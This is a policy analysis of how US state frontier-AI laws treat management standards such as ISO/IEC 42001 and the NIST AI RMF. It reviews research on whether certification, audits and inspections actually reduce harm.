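State laws mention standards more often than they require anyone to follow them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain almost the same clause on standards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also has the clause in the version the state Senate passed, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law kept it. All three apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

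| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of standards | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer's published framework describes how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices | An explanation |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended in March 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | The framework describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same thing | A fuller explanation |
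| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026; starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Almost the same clause as California's, plus an annual independent audit | An explanation and an audit |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Protects some companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance or a similar framework | A defence |
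| Colorado SB 26-189 | Replaced the 2024 AI Act in May 2026; due to start 1 January 2027 | Names no standard | Neither a duty nor a defence |

California's wording would allow a developer to explain that it had studied ISO/IEC 42001 and decided to use none of it. New York requires developers to give more detail, but they can also decide to use none of the standard. California and Illinois both say that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practice when they publish information about a new model.

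These laws also require a developer to comply with its own framework, so a standard becomes binding once the developer promises there to follow it. A developer that promises to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and then fails to do so breaks the law. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois bill has the same limits. However, a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less, and a lawyer will probably advise it to write "we consider relevant standards" instead of naming one.

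Regulators could limit such vagueness. New York's amendments, which the governor signed on 27 March, give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in its state's law every year in light of widely accepted standards.

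California and New York also let regulators designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting rules. A developer that chooses this option complies with the state's rules if it follows the federal document, and breaks state law if it doesn't. A voluntary NIST guideline could therefore become binding on developers that choose it, but only if its reporting requirements were at least roughly as strict as the state's. Illinois has a similar option, but the federal document must also require independent audits.

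Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an outside auditor to check the developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In the Senate's version, the auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

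The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the bill's section on frameworks, which largely means whether it has written a framework and followed it. A developer whose framework sets a high threshold for danger could therefore pass more easily than a competitor with a stricter one. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company finances but not for frontier AI.

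California may help fill that gap. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported in September that the governor had signed two bills on independent audits and assessments. Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* identifies one as Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for such audits.

Texas's AI law (Texas Legislature, 2025) overrides any local rules on AI and mainly prohibits deliberate abuses, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. Fines for violations that a company can't correct range from $80,000 to $200,000. The law also provides a defence, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises as protecting anyone who substantially complies with the AI RMF or similar recognised standards. The bill's wording appears narrower. It protects a company that follows NIST's generative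 AI profile or another recognised framework and discovers its own violation through an internal review. On that reading, a company that followed the profile but learned of the violation from a journalist would not have this defence.

Colorado once planned the strongest reward for using a standard. Its 2024 law required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, and they could show that care by having a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as another basis for the programme. The legislature repealed the law before its main duties took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences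 among the parts removed.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives people rights instead. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of an automated decision can learn what part the software played, correct wrong data and ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The act does not name any NIST or ISO document, and complying with the act is not a defence under other laws, such as those against discrimination. A rejected applicant will probably find these rights more useful than knowing that the employer kept a risk register. But the rights apply after the decision, and a risk programme might have prevented some of the mistakes.

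Several of these laws may not survive in their present form. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that California's and New York's laws could conflict with such federal efforts. In May, the firm's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the start of Colorado's new act.

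### What a legal reward protects against

Suppose a state fined medical advice services for careless advice but protected any company that followed the AI RMF. Company B would be protected despite its high miss rate, because it followed the process and stayed within its own limit. A competitor that missed far fewer emergencies but kept poor records would not be protected. The defence would protect company B from the accusation that it hadn't tried, without helping the patients whose heart attacks it missed.

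There are fair arguments for such a defence. A company can control its process, but its results depend partly on luck. Small firms benefit from knowing in advance what the law expects, and some firms that would otherwise do nothing may adopt the framework to get the protection. If following the framework prevents enough accidents, the public could be safer overall even though a few careless companies escape a fine.

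That last argument depends on evidence that the process works, which nobody has for AI. The reward is also hard to apply to the AI RMF, because the text sets no minimum number of subcategories that a court could use to decide whether a company "substantially" complied. Once a company has qualified, the law gives it no further reason to improve.

A safer approach is to treat compliance with a process standard as evidence of care that a regulator or an injured person could rebut with evidence of bad results. The EU's presumption of conformity works somewhat like this. A separate Illinois bill is riskier. It would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A developer could meet that condition without showing that its protocol works.

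### Evidence from AI

No published study seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification or use of the AI RMF reduces the harm companies cause.

The closest evidence is about whether companies comply at all. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias and to publish a summary of the audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, which is a serious weakness in the law and also means that those without reports or notices did not necessarily break it.

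The people who check compliance can also disagree. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. If two public bodies can differ this much over whether a company has published an audit and a notice, private auditors are likely to differ more over whether its risk management is adequate.

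### Evidence from older management standards

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with older standards on quality, the environment and workplace safety, which researchers have studied for decades. The main difficulty in these studies is that well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. Suppose careful companies have 5 accidents a year for every 1,000 workers and careless ones have 15, and that certification changes nothing. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, the certified group will average 7 accidents and the uncertified group 13. In a simple comparison, certification would appear to nearly halve accidents.

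The most relevant evidence from workplace safety is *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel. They combined records from large certifiers with American injury data to study OHSAS 18001, a safety-management standard which ISO 45001 has since replaced. Certified workplaces were already safer than others before certification, which confirms the problem of self-selection. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%, a large effect for a process standard. But companies chose when to seek certification, so other changes at the same time, such as a new manager who took safety seriously, may explain some of the reduction.

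In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 California companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly at most, and the total cost of injuries didn't fall. A standard can therefore benefit a company without doing much for the people the company might hurt, which may help explain why companies adopt standards that haven't been shown to improve safety.

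In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, complied better with clean-air law, after a statistical correction for which facilities chose to join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found no such benefit from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own safety and environmental programme, which at that time had no outside certification and no real penalties. Its members improved no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. The voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers resemble Responsible Care more closely than they resemble ISO 14001, although the White House accord at least calls for outside auditors.

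Randomised studies avoid self-selection, but the best ones are about inspections and audits rather than standards. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. The effect on injuries is smaller than the estimate for OHSAS 18001, but it is more trustworthy because the companies didn't choose to be inspected.

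### Certificates that change little

Some companies adopt a standard symbolically, writing the documents and passing the audit while their engineers and managers work as they did before. Researchers call this decoupling. In an AI company, for example, a risk committee might meet every month while the product team sets release dates without reading its minutes.

Kroll and colleagues call model-focused auditing and documentation of this kind "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". That description is harsh but fair for a company that never checks whether its paperwork affects any decision. It is less fair to documentation in general, because investigators need records to find out what went wrong.

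Studies of older standards show that the quality of adoption varies a lot. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that among American facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly later had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006), Christmann and Taylor surveyed certified companies in China and found that they took ISO 9000 standards more seriously when their customers monitored them and were likely to punish failures. A bank that asks an AI supplier for evidence of how the supplier uses its management system may therefore benefit more than one that only asks for the certificate.

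An auditor who depends on a company for future business may also overlook that it follows a standard only on paper. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. In this group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution.

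Companies that seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification choose and pay their auditors, much as the Gujarat plants did. The Illinois bill bans fees that depend on the result, but developers still choose their auditor and can switch the next year. Accreditation gives some protection that the Gujarat auditors may not have had. Even so, the evidence is stronger for having a regulator assign auditors to AI companies and recheck a sample of their work than for relying on conflict-of-interest rules.

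### How far the findings carry over to AI

The results for OHSAS 18001 give some reason to expect benefits from ISO/IEC 42001. Both standards require managers to take responsibility, look for hazards and learn from incidents. Many AI failures have ordinary causes that these routines could catch, such as a team never testing a product with the people who would use it.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect for AI, though. A management system that depends on feedback works less well without it, and companies may hear less about AI errors than about workplace injuries. An employer usually finds out when a worker loses a finger, and American law requires many employers to record it. If a company's hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the company and the applicant may never learn of the mistake. Injuries to staff also cost the employer money through insurance and lost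 work, while much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company.

AI products also change faster than most factories. A chemical plant keeps much of the same equipment from one annual audit to the next, but an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. A certified company is supposed to reassess its risks after such changes, but a yearly audit can check only a sample of them to see whether it did. The older studies are almost no guide to the worst risks of frontier models, because they measured frequent harms such as injuries and emissions. A 20% reduction in common accidents doesn't imply a 20% lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

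Researchers could study whether certification reduces incidents by comparing newly certified companies with applicants that are still waiting, which probably have a similar attitude to safety. Certifiers already know when each company applied and when it passed, but the study would also need a reliable count of incidents at both groups. State reporting laws will supply some of this data for frontier developers, and Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at NIST and another that insurers would share. Early counts would need careful interpretation, since a company with a new management system may report more incidents simply because it has started to look for them.
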